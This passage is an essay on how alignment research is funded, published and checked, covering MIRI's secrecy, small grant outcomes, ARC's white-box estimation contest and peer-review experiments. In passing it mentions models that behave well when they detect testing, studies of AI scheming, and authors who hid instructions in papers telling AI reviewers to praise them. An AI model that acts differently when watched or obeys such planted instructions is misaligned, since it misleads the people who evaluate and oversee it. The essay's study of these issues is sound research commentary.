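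Secrecy seems to have done more of this damage than freedom from publication pressure, and the best evidence is MIRI's other work. In the same years, several of its researchers followed their own interests and made the results public. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming in advance where the boundary between the agent and its surroundings lies. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner considers. MIRI considered these its most interesting public work of 2020. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", and MIRI was delighted with the research it prompted elsewhere.

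MIRI let its mathematicians in particular follow their own research taste, and it didn't expect them all to share one view of the problem. Their public work was exploratory by any reasonable standard, and anyone could criticise it. It is a flawed comparison with the closed programme, because the topics and many of the people were different, MIRI chose what to release, and the praise for the work comes from MIRI itself. MIRI also warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. Still, the comparison suggests that the closed programme could have left a better record without a quota of papers.

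MIRI's earlier history suggests the same. Before 2018 it had a reputation for explaining itself poorly, and its main funder was still unsure after consulting 12 reviewers and 100 hours of work by Dewey. But one outsider changed her mind after reading the logical induction paper. After 2018 she would have had nothing similar to read from the main programme. The effect of secrecy on what outsiders could check is therefore much easier to see than its effect on the quality of the work. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect on quality because MIRI changed several other things at about the same time, including the type of research and the size of the team.

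In 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision to withhold research was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. It generated less than he might have hoped, because MIRI kept the most informative data private along with the research.

In 2016, when MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, it presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano, who then wrote reviews for the funder. Two or three outsiders on similar terms could have followed the 2017 projects, told donors whether the work was any good, and explained at the end which of Soares's three causes was most likely, without releasing technical details. Researchers might have felt less free with a sceptic following their work. MIRI would also have had to find people who were competent, independent and willing to keep the work confidential,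 and in 2016 Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even competent reviewers.

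## Independent grantees, small theory groups and company researchers

Many alignment researchers have no large donor, public fundraiser or director writing long updates, as MIRI did. They work alone for six months or a year on a few tens of thousands of dollars, and when the money runs out there may be no paper and nobody to announce that the project is over. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what one batch of small grants had produced.

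### What became of 23 small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and gave them mostly to small, speculative projects. Sempere reviewed its November 2018 and April 2019 grant rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to show results. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google and two community forums, then judged how the project had gone compared with what one might have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000 in total, because of possible conflicts of interest.

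| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| more successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| as successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| total | 23 | $803,650 |

Only some of this money paid for research. For example, one grant went to someone who makes videos about alignment, and another kept a community centre in Moscow open.

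Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and Sempere found little information about six others. The success rate was 48% (11/23) if all six failed and 74% (17/23) if all six succeeded. Weighted by grant size, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the six received 36% of the money. They averaged about $48,000 each, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so Sempere could find out least about some of the biggest grants.

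At first he was inclined to treat silence as failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to follow or hard to find. The true success rate is therefore probably above 48%. This slightly strengthens the case for insulation, since some of the quiet grantees had been working. But other researchers can't build on work they can't find, so these hidden successes are about as useful to them as failures.

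Sempere compared grants with expectations rather than adding up what they achieved. A fund with nine failures and one discovery that changes the field does better than a fund with eight modest successes in ten. He found the success rate disappointing at first, then thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately takes risks.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to succeed much more often. Sempere noted that this favours people who can afford to work unpaid until they have proved themselves. Most individual researchers did well, as far as he could tell, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. The link with vague plans may be partly hindsight, because it is easy to call a plan vague after it has failed.

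He wrote an assessment of every grant, showed it to some of the fund's managers and published only two examples. He thought that most of the grantees had probably taken sensible risks, and that a public verdict based on a quick search could hurt them unfairly. The managers who saw the full version could learn from it, but donors and other researchers couldn't. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review.

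### The fund's own accounts

Some plans to check the work did exist. In *April 2019* (2019), the announcement of one of the two rounds, a fund manager recommended three independent researchers for $30,000 each to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. He wrote that MIRI's researchers would assess the quality of the grantees' work. The MIRI researchers knew the subject, but they came from the same small circle, and one of the grantees had founded a company with the fund manager.

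Another manager, Oliver Habryka, recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to stop an AI system from having large side effects. Habryka thought the work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems. He still supported it because researchers he trusted were enthusiastic, and because Turner wrote up his ideas clearly and asked for criticism early.

The managers mostly expected to look closely at a grantee's past work when she applied again. That gives the review consequences for people who want more money, but it misses anyone who takes one grant and leaves, and those people are the most likely to have drifted.

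Some grantees also asked the Long-Term Future Fund not to describe their work in public. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* that another 13 did so over the next 11 months, and that 25 more asked to be anonymous. The Long-Term Future Fund (2021) said that if reporting was a serious obstacle, it could refer applicants to private donors who didn't need to report anything.

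Linchuan Zhang, who wrote most of the 2024 document, had become slightly more doubtful about anonymity. It was meant for sensitive personal matters and, less often, for dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some people now requested it just because a public record of their funding was a nuisance. Their requests are understandable, but they leave others with less information. At least one other manager disagreed with Zhang.

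The 2024 document also describes how some grants turned out. Joshua Clymer got $1,500 for computing time and published a paper and a benchmark. Most universities would have needed at least as long to process an application for that sum as his experiment took. He and his colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally do so on hard ones, even when they probably have the knowledge to.

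Logan Smith got $40,000 for six months to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. The outcome Zhang describes is instead research on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. If Smith changed direction, the grant evidently allowed it. Zhang considered this research, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected strongly that Anthropic's version was worth far more, because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to justify building on the idea. Zhang admitted to lacking the expertise to settle the disagreement.

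These are the fund's own accounts of grants it chose to highlight for donors, so they can't narrow Sempere's range. But they show that even when a grant produces a public result, it may still be unclear whether the grant was worthwhile.

In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it, after it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's chair explains that other funders had entered the field and that the managers had more valuable things to do. The chair also thought that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so a new team should not inherit the name. That is a fair reason, but it also means that anyone who wants to learn from those grants now has to find the people who made them.

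### A theory group that invites strangers to beat it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, was the most optimistic of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants to it from 2022, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy gave the larger grant as general support over two years, so ARC could spend it on whatever research it thought best.

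ARC used this kind of freedom to change its agenda. It had been studying how to get a model to report what it knows. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show may predict a peaceful picture after a burglar tampers with the camera, even though it has in some sense registered the burglary. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, calls the idea philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By 2025 ARC had moved to the quantitative question of whether one can predict a network's behavior from its internal weights at least as well as by running it many times.

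Sampling, which means running a network on many inputs, is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one in a billion inputs, a million test runs have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A very capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well. ARC wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the weights alone, then train the model to lower that chance.

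Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for the simplest case, networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

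To get an average error of about $\varepsilon$ in a network $n$ units wide, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the number of layers is fixed, so its advantage grows with width. In tests on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They published their proofs and code.

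The method gets worse in deeper networks. If $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $K$ is the highest order of statistic that the method tracks, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

Going from four layers to 32 makes $L/n$ eight times larger. With $K = 3$, the limit on the error then grows by a factor of $8^3$, or 512, while sampling has no comparable problem with depth.

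ARC then ran a public contest to improve on its method. After a warm-up round on networks with eight hidden layers, it set the first phase with prizes on deeper networks, where its method was weak, with 32 layers and a width of 256. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's review of the results written with help from a language model, counts 67 forum threads on the contest by the time the phase closed in August. One team measured how fast the error of ARC's method grows with depth and got exponents of 2.69 for $K = 3$ and 4.13 for $K = 4$, close to what ARC had conjectured. The same team changed one step of the method and cut its error by 77%.

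Even this improved version had nearly eight times the error of the best sampling-type method on the same networks. That method runs inputs through the network, but spaces them very evenly instead of choosing them at random. ARC had expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling, so the first public evidence for deep networks went against that expectation. The organisers had not yet announced results on the hidden test networks. Even a numerical contest needs somebody to check the winners, and the organisers had removed the top two entries, whose scores were better than any published technique could explain.

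AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes the next phase, which used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, with a deadline of 17 October 2026. The networks' depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, the same as in ARC's own four-layer tests, so ARC's approach should do better in this phase.

The contest gives dozens of strangers a reason to find weaknesses in ARC's work, and it provides a score that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. MIRI's closed programme never had either. The contest didn't require ARC to publish often, but it did require a problem with a right answer, and ARC took years to get to such a problem. A funder who had demanded measurable results in 2022 might have pushed ARC towards an easier one.

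The score covers only a small part of the plan, however, because it is for random networks and the goal is to align trained ones. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers is frank about the rest. To handle trained networks, ARC has to identify the structure that training adds, and it doesn't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He writes that continued failure here would be a huge red flag. ARC has spent very little time on realistic data, or on deciding what behaviour to train towards. It also hopes for a tool that can detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this as a precise conjecture.

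The Alignment Research Center's website also links to a series of posts in which a former employee, David Matolcsi, examines the obstacles to its plans, so a donor who can't follow the mathematics can at least read what an informed critic thinks.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The plan assumes that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. He still considers the plan the best single backup in case today's methods fail, and estimates that ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within six to 12 months.

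Nobody can check the 10% or the 0.4 points. The last prediction is more useful to a funder because it has a set period, after which she can ask what happened. ARC will still be the main judge of its own failure, as MIRI was, but this time outsiders will be able to compare its verdict with the theorems, code and contest results.

### Two smaller cases

Vanessa Kosoy's public work at MIRI on infra-Bayesianism is part of her learning-theoretic programme, in which she looks for theorems about what an agent can learn and what it will then do. A mathematician can check such theorems without holding any view about AI, but a correct proof doesn't help anyone judge whether the theorems apply to the systems that companies build.

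Another researcher, who works on his own grant, studies how one intelligent agent could come to trust another. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he reports how he used his 2025 funding. He took on four trainees, two of whom became co-authors of a paper he had drafted the year before. He also recorded most of the group's meetings so that he could post videos explaining the research, but he admits he has been bad at that part of the work.

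He wrote the update mainly because the funding platform Manifund reminded him to. In this case, that was enough to produce the short yearly note that supporters of shielding researchers from publication pressure can offer critics. Without the update, a later evaluator might have classed him under "very little information".

People who survey the field have the same difficulty as Sempere. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, tries to include early and obscure work, but says that "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Anyone who uses such a review to measure how exploratory the field is will undercount the researchers whom insulation from publication pressure is supposed to help.

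### What funders ask for in return

Government money for alignment comes with much closer supervision. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the length of a grant depends on the project. AISI supported over 60 projects in the first round, with an average of about £450,000 each. The guidance doesn't require a certain number of papers, so in one sense these researchers are free from publication pressure.

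UK AISI grantees have plenty of other obligations. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee submits a report on the project's milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. It also expects regular progress updates against financial and non-financial measures, and may hold check-in meetings. The grantee then submits a final report, and AISI reviews whether the project has met all the agreed outcomes.

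How much this discourages exploration depends on how AISI responds when a researcher misses a milestone. The guidance makes payment depend on submitting the report, which a researcher can do even if her idea has failed. If AISI's staff accept a report explaining why the idea failed, the terms resemble the frequent feedback without early punishment that Manso's model favours. If they stop paying, the terms are closer to the version of the lemonade game in which players could lose their stands. The final check against agreed outcomes seems more likely to discourage exploration, because it gives a researcher who finds a better question halfway through a reason to keep working on the old one.

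AISI's selection criteria contain the same tension. Applicants must show originality beyond incremental improvement, but also clear objectives, expected results and tangible outputs. A mathematician who wants four years to find out whether a question makes sense would struggle to meet the second requirement. However, shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert research sponsor before an independent panel judges them. If the sponsor stays involved after the grant is awarded, AISI has someone who can tell whether slow progress is due to a hard problem or a lack of effort.

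The terms also favour institutions. Applicants need to belong to a university, a nonprofit or a company, so most of the independent researchers in Sempere's sample would have needed a host organisation. Anyone paid in arrears also needs savings or an employer to cover the first month.

The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes a looser approach. EA Funds says that the new fund will usually make grants of less than $150,000 and accept applications at any time. It wants the fund to be "tolerant of failure", expecting most grants to yield little or nothing but hoping that a few great successes will make up for the rest. The fund itself promises quarterly public reports with some account of its grants' impact, though private grants will be included only in the totals.

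This makes the funder responsible for reporting, and one report can cover 50 people. It will work only if somebody asks those people what they did. A fund that expects most of its grants to fail also can't learn much from any single failure, so it has to track results over several years. The old fund left that tracking to a volunteer.

Some funders pay for research to be written up separately from the research itself. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn finished research, already public on LessWrong, into a form that academics would read. Outside writers did much of this conversion. The fund's managers hoped to get most of the benefits of academic publication without asking senior researchers to adopt academic habits. Under such an arrangement, researchers can explore first, and the decision about what deserves a paper can wait until the results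 are known.

### Inside the companies

A salaried researcher at an AI company may never need to worry about journals or grants. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and later led ARC. He told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" at OpenAI, and that people there could still pursue research with no obvious commercial use as the business grew. He thought staying insulated would be harder now.

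From about 2022, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened their control over what employees could publish as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee said the company's publication review was mostly about appearances, and described it to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff.

Besides discouraging some projects, this kind of review may skew what companies publish toward AI's benefits. A former researcher said that OpenAI set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides.

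Suppose a company's researchers produce 20 sound results, ten reassuring and ten worrying, and its internal reviewers clear nine of the reassuring ones and five of the worrying ones for publication. Outsiders then see 14 papers, of which 64% are reassuring, when the true share is half. All 14 could pass the strictest peer review, because the bias comes from the six results that were withheld. Projects that researchers never started would add to the bias and leave no record even inside the company.

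The evidence for this comes from a few former employees, at least one of them anonymous, and people who leave a company often have complaints about it. Their account is still plausible because a firm has reason to prefer good news about its products.

Google DeepMind's published work shows that such controls don't stop all bad news. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's survey, lists 14 outputs from DeepMind's safety researchers. One tests whether advanced models can act by stealth and recognise their own situation, a subject that does little to promote those models. Another reports that sparse autoencoders, a technique Smith and Anthropic had helped develop, gave disappointing results on practical tasks, and that the team would put less effort into them.

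That second report is the kind of account other researchers would have wanted from MIRI in 2020. A well-funded group tried a popular method, found that it fell short and explained why it was moving on, which let other researchers adjust. Publishing was probably easier because the finding threatened no product and gave little away to competitors. The DeepMind papers are good evidence that the company's researchers can publish failures, but weak evidence about how often they are stopped from doing so, because a list of published work can't show what the company held back.

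When OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company said that it would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. With no product to sell in the meantime, the company has less reason to rush a release or hide an awkward result from customers. But there are also fewer occasions when anyone outside must examine its work. Its researchers are accountable to investors, who can ask questions and withdraw their support. Those investors have a financial stake in the company's success, though, and few of them could tell a sound alignment method from a merely persuasive one.

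## The dispute over peer review in alignment research

Academic referees are better placed than investors to tell sound alignment research from persuasive writing, but many researchers outside AI companies never submit work to them. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, urged these researchers to write for academics in *Publish or perish* (2023), a short LessWrong post that started a long argument.

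### Why some researchers don't write papers

According to Transformer, Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concluded that they lacked an incentive, so their funding would have to depend on legible output, meaning results that an outsider can find, understand and assess. A donor who took his advice would deliberately bring back publication pressure.

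Colleagues have usually read the same things, so they can miss relevant work from other fields. Academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep reinventing methods that the older field already has. A referee from that field would probably notice. Nobody has measured how often this happens, though, and the complaint comes from people who feel that others have ignored their work.

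Not knowing how to write a paper is easier to fix. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund paid people to turn forum posts into academic writing.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works outside academia, defended the third reason in the discussion beneath Krueger's post. He distinguished working something out, explaining it to other people who worry about AI risk, and explaining it to machine learning researchers in general. He thought that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would reduce how much researchers did of the first two by half or more, and that the damage would be greater if the prospect of a conference changed what they chose to study. If the reduction is half, conference publication would have to double each finding's value to the field to make up for the lost work.

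Byrnes also thought that existing incentives already favoured visible signs of progress over progress itself, because those signs earn researchers grants, jobs and status. He saw easier ways to reach outsiders, such as writing a blog post without the field's jargon or posting a preprint without peer review. He expected academics who care about AI risk, such as Krueger, to bring them the good ideas anyway.

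Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to people other than the author. Each researcher can be right that a paper isn't worth her time, and the field can still end up with too few papers. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, scientists leave risky experiments to others for much the same reason. The commenter also warned that it is easy to believe you are making real progress when a referee would quickly show that somebody had already done the work, or that you hadn't thought it through.

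Byrnes and this commenter may both be right about incentives, because they have different audiences in mind. A grantee whose donors read LessWrong has a strong incentive to look productive there and little reason to write for a computer science department.

Others objected to tying money to papers at all. One commenter on *Publish or perish* pointed out that thousands of people already have to produce legible output to stay funded, and asked what another dozen would add. The reply was that funders don't pay those thousands for the right kind of output. Another commenter, a former neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" when readers could respond in the comments.

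All of this evidence is personal testimony. Byrnes's estimate and the neuroscientist's relief come from their own experience at work, and a forum discussion tends to attract people who already like forums.

### Do visible results favour easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that most of the field chooses problems because they are easy, and that these are mostly the wrong problems. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows, a problem ARC used to study. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and switches to policy-related work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges between them. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has made progress on something,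 even though nobody can easily measure whether his work will matter for human survival.

This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year a funder renews the grants of only those with something to show, who make up 20% of the people on hard problems and 80% of the people on easy ones. After two rounds of renewals, two people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. This can happen even if everyone is honest and hardworking and the funder doesn't prefer easy problems. Giving all 100 a three-year grant would remove both rounds.

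So far, this is a good argument for insulation, but in Wentworth's story Alice leaves because she doesn't know how to proceed, and a longer grant would not have changed that. His other explanation for the drift has even less to do with money. A researcher reaches the core of a hard problem, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier, then finds a justification for doing so. Freedom from publication pressure won't prevent this, and it might make it easier to hide.

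Wentworth's own remedy is to recruit different people. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years out of a PhD, and that such people should form a community mostly separate from the current field. This would mean better selection, which also seemed to account for much of the Howard Hughes investigators' success. It would also mean more seclusion, which is the opposite of what Krueger wants.

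Wentworth says he takes it as given that the field has drifted to easy problems. He bases his explanations on conversations with researchers and his impressions of ILIAD, a theory conference where he thought people did see ways into the hard problems. The conference's organisers share some of his concern. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), they describe the alignment work at machine learning conferences and companies as heavily slanted towards near-term questions that experiments can answer. But they add that this is partly for good reasons, because researchers now have capable models on which to test their ideas. The shift to experiments would look much the same whether it happened because experiments had become informative or because they were easy. Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

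A funder with several hundred old grants could test part of this by checking whether it renewed grants less often for people working on harder problems. It would first need judges who agreed on which problems were hard.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, raises a different worry about visible progress in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and politicians understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release an AI system until it was solved, and illegible if they would overlook it and release the system anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so the work may be worth little or even do harm. He adds that if leaders can't understand a problem, researchers and funders probably can't either, which would explain why so few people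 work on it.

The argument depends on leaders holding back when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will go ahead regardless, solving a problem they already know about makes the system safer without hastening anything. The same commenter asked for examples, and worried that scarce researchers might abandon urgent problems for "fruitless navel-gazing". Paul Christiano's answer, as Wei Dai reconstructs it, is that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem to learn how to tackle a less legible one.

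Wei Dai gave examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that powerful defensive technology may be of little use if attackers keep the advantage, and another is whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy. He admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about getting the relevant people to understand them all.

Wei Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and more urgent. Some of Krueger's critics might find this uncomfortable. Making a problem legible takes a lot of explaining to people who don't yet see why it matters, so his argument supports letting researchers choose their own topics, but not letting them keep their work to themselves. A conference paper may still be the wrong way to explain the problem, since the referees may not see why it matters either.

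### Friends who check one another's work

Critics of forum publishing worry about who checks the work. Transformer describes a field where researchers, funders and company staff share offices, homes and relationships in a few parts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and where a small circle of donors also pays for much of the training. Coefficient Giving, one of those donors, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Even people who work on alignment professionally must earn the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum.

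The article's best example of this effect is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls it misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Some academics have joined in too, and Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some of the correction came from inside the field, when Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results from one of the most popular techniques.

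People in a close community may also keep their criticism to themselves. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people stopped the field from saying who was reasoning badly or lying. The writer found that he had voted strongly against an old forum post challenging this reluctance, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. This is one person's memory of one vote, but readers' votes help decide what people on these forums see. If many others voted for similar reasons, the discussion could look open while fewer people saw the least welcome criticism. A conference referee can be blunt with less risk because the author doesn't know who she is.

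Defenders reply that familiarity saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that someone he already knows is much easier to deal with than a stranger he has to vet. Discussion on the forums is also often detailed, quick and good-natured, and few people describe conference reviews that way. In Boudreau's experiment on grant proposals, the evaluators who were closest to a proposal's topic judged it most harshly, although they didn't know whose ideas they were judging.

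The field also loses some of its audience by being insular. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users are overconfident beginners, and Saphra compares how people used to see alignment researchers with the suspicion they feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Peer review can help with this even if it finds few mistakes, because outsiders use it to decide whom to take seriously. This increases the field's influence, which is easy to confuse with improving its accuracy.

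The most detailed criticism of the research itself is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. It compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a clear theory to test. The paper argues that the scheming studies show similar habits. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it says that a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of these studies, and that sincere worry about AI could lead them to over-interpret what they find.

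Anyone can check whether the scheming papers have proper controls by reading them, so this criticism doesn't rest on testimony alone. It is weaker evidence that insularity causes poor controls, because Summerfield and colleagues didn't compare insiders' papers with outsiders' papers, or reviewed papers with unreviewed ones.

The ape-language research also counts against the view that peer review is the answer. In 1969, *Science*, one of the most selective journals, published a famous early report of a chimpanzee learning sign language. Much of the correction came ten years later, when Herbert Terrace and colleagues reviewed videotapes of their own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that he was often copying his teachers. The tapes showed what Nim had done, whereas referees had only the written account. For a study of scheming, the equivalent of the tapes would be the complete record of the model's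 answers, including runs with no scheming. Researchers can release that record with a forum post as easily as with a paper.

### When months seem like years

Many alignment researchers object more simply that peer review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world." Jacob Hilton described the view of someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years: "We can't be standing around writing."

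Hobbhahn is talking about the wait for review and Hilton about the writing, and the wait is easier to deal with. Machine learning researchers of every kind now post preprints before they submit. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. If colleagues can read a result as soon as it is posted, a three-month review delays only the referees' approval. A young researcher who needs that approval to get a job still has to wait for it, since the forums can't provide it either.

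Writing a conference paper takes time that a researcher could spend on research. How much time it adds depends on what she would have written otherwise. If she would have left her results in a notebook, all the work of explaining them is extra, but a careful forum post would already have required much of it. In either case, she also has to find related research, follow the conference's format and answer referees. Finding related research is tedious, but it is also how she would learn that someone else had already done the same work.

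Speed also makes mistakes more harmful. If a field moves so fast that three months matter, people will build on a wrong result before anyone corrects it.

The speed argument also fits badly with the case for long grants. Someone who expects decisive events within two years has no use for a five-year grant and should want to know within months whether a project is failing. Some people hold both views, perhaps because they are unsure how much time is left and want to prepare for either case. But a researcher can't say there is no time for three months of review and also ask for several years without checks on her work.

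### The same papers, two committees

Whether peer review is worth the trouble depends on how good the reviewing is. The planted-error trials in medicine tested whether referees notice mistakes. Machine learning has better evidence on whether referees agree with each other.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. That sounds tolerable until one looks only at the accepted papers. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of what it saw, and in half of the disagreements a given committee was the one that said yes. So the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down was about

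$$\frac{0.26 / 2}{0.225} \approx 0.58$$

or somewhat more than half. If both committees had drawn papers from a hat, it would have been 77.5%.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again. Reviewing was therefore about as arbitrary as before, despite complaints that growth had ruined it. The organisers also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary.

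Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later followed up on the 2014 papers. Referees' scores did not correlate with later citations for the accepted papers, but rejected papers that appeared elsewhere did tend to have more citations if they had scored better. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

These experiments are the strongest evidence in the dispute, and they count against Krueger's proposal more than against peer review. Referees help readers by filtering out weak work, but a donor who makes a grant depend on one acceptance is relying on them for something they do badly. If a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each attempt, it has an 87.5% chance of getting in within three. But each attempt takes three months or more, so an unlucky researcher could wait most of a year for a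 decision that is a poor measure of her as a researcher. With a one-year grant, she would do better to write three safe papers than one ambitious one.

The strain has since worsened. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, another large conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Early-career researchers do much of this kind of reviewing without pay. Some of them use a chatbot to do it, and some authors have hidden instructions in their papers telling the chatbot to praise the work.

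Conference organisers have begun to use AI openly instead. The Alignment Journal, a new publication for the field, summarised these experiments on its blog. For AAAI's 2026 conference, an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review, without a score, for each of 22,977 papers. This took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities, most of all on finding technical errors. The AI was weakest at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% said its review had changed their evaluation. At ICLR, another conference, an AI program sent reviewers private advice on randomly chosen reviews. Of those who got advice, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 89% of the time. This shows that the reviews improved, but two committees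 could still disagree about a paper even if both wrote excellent reviews.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could devise. Two other recent comparisons gave mixed results. In one, human referees raised more varied points than ChatGPT on 119 medical articles, while in the other, two editors preferred AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

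This changes the choice a good deal for a researcher free from publication pressure. She used to need a journal or a patient friend to find her technical mistakes. Now she can get much of that help in a day, at little cost, and a group that keeps its work secret could do the same on its own computers. Manso's model favours this kind of feedback. But she can ignore a private report, and nobody else will know what was in it, so it doesn't make her accountable to anyone. It is also least reliable on whether the work matters, which is what Wentworth and the people he criticises disagree about.

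### ILIAD's proceedings

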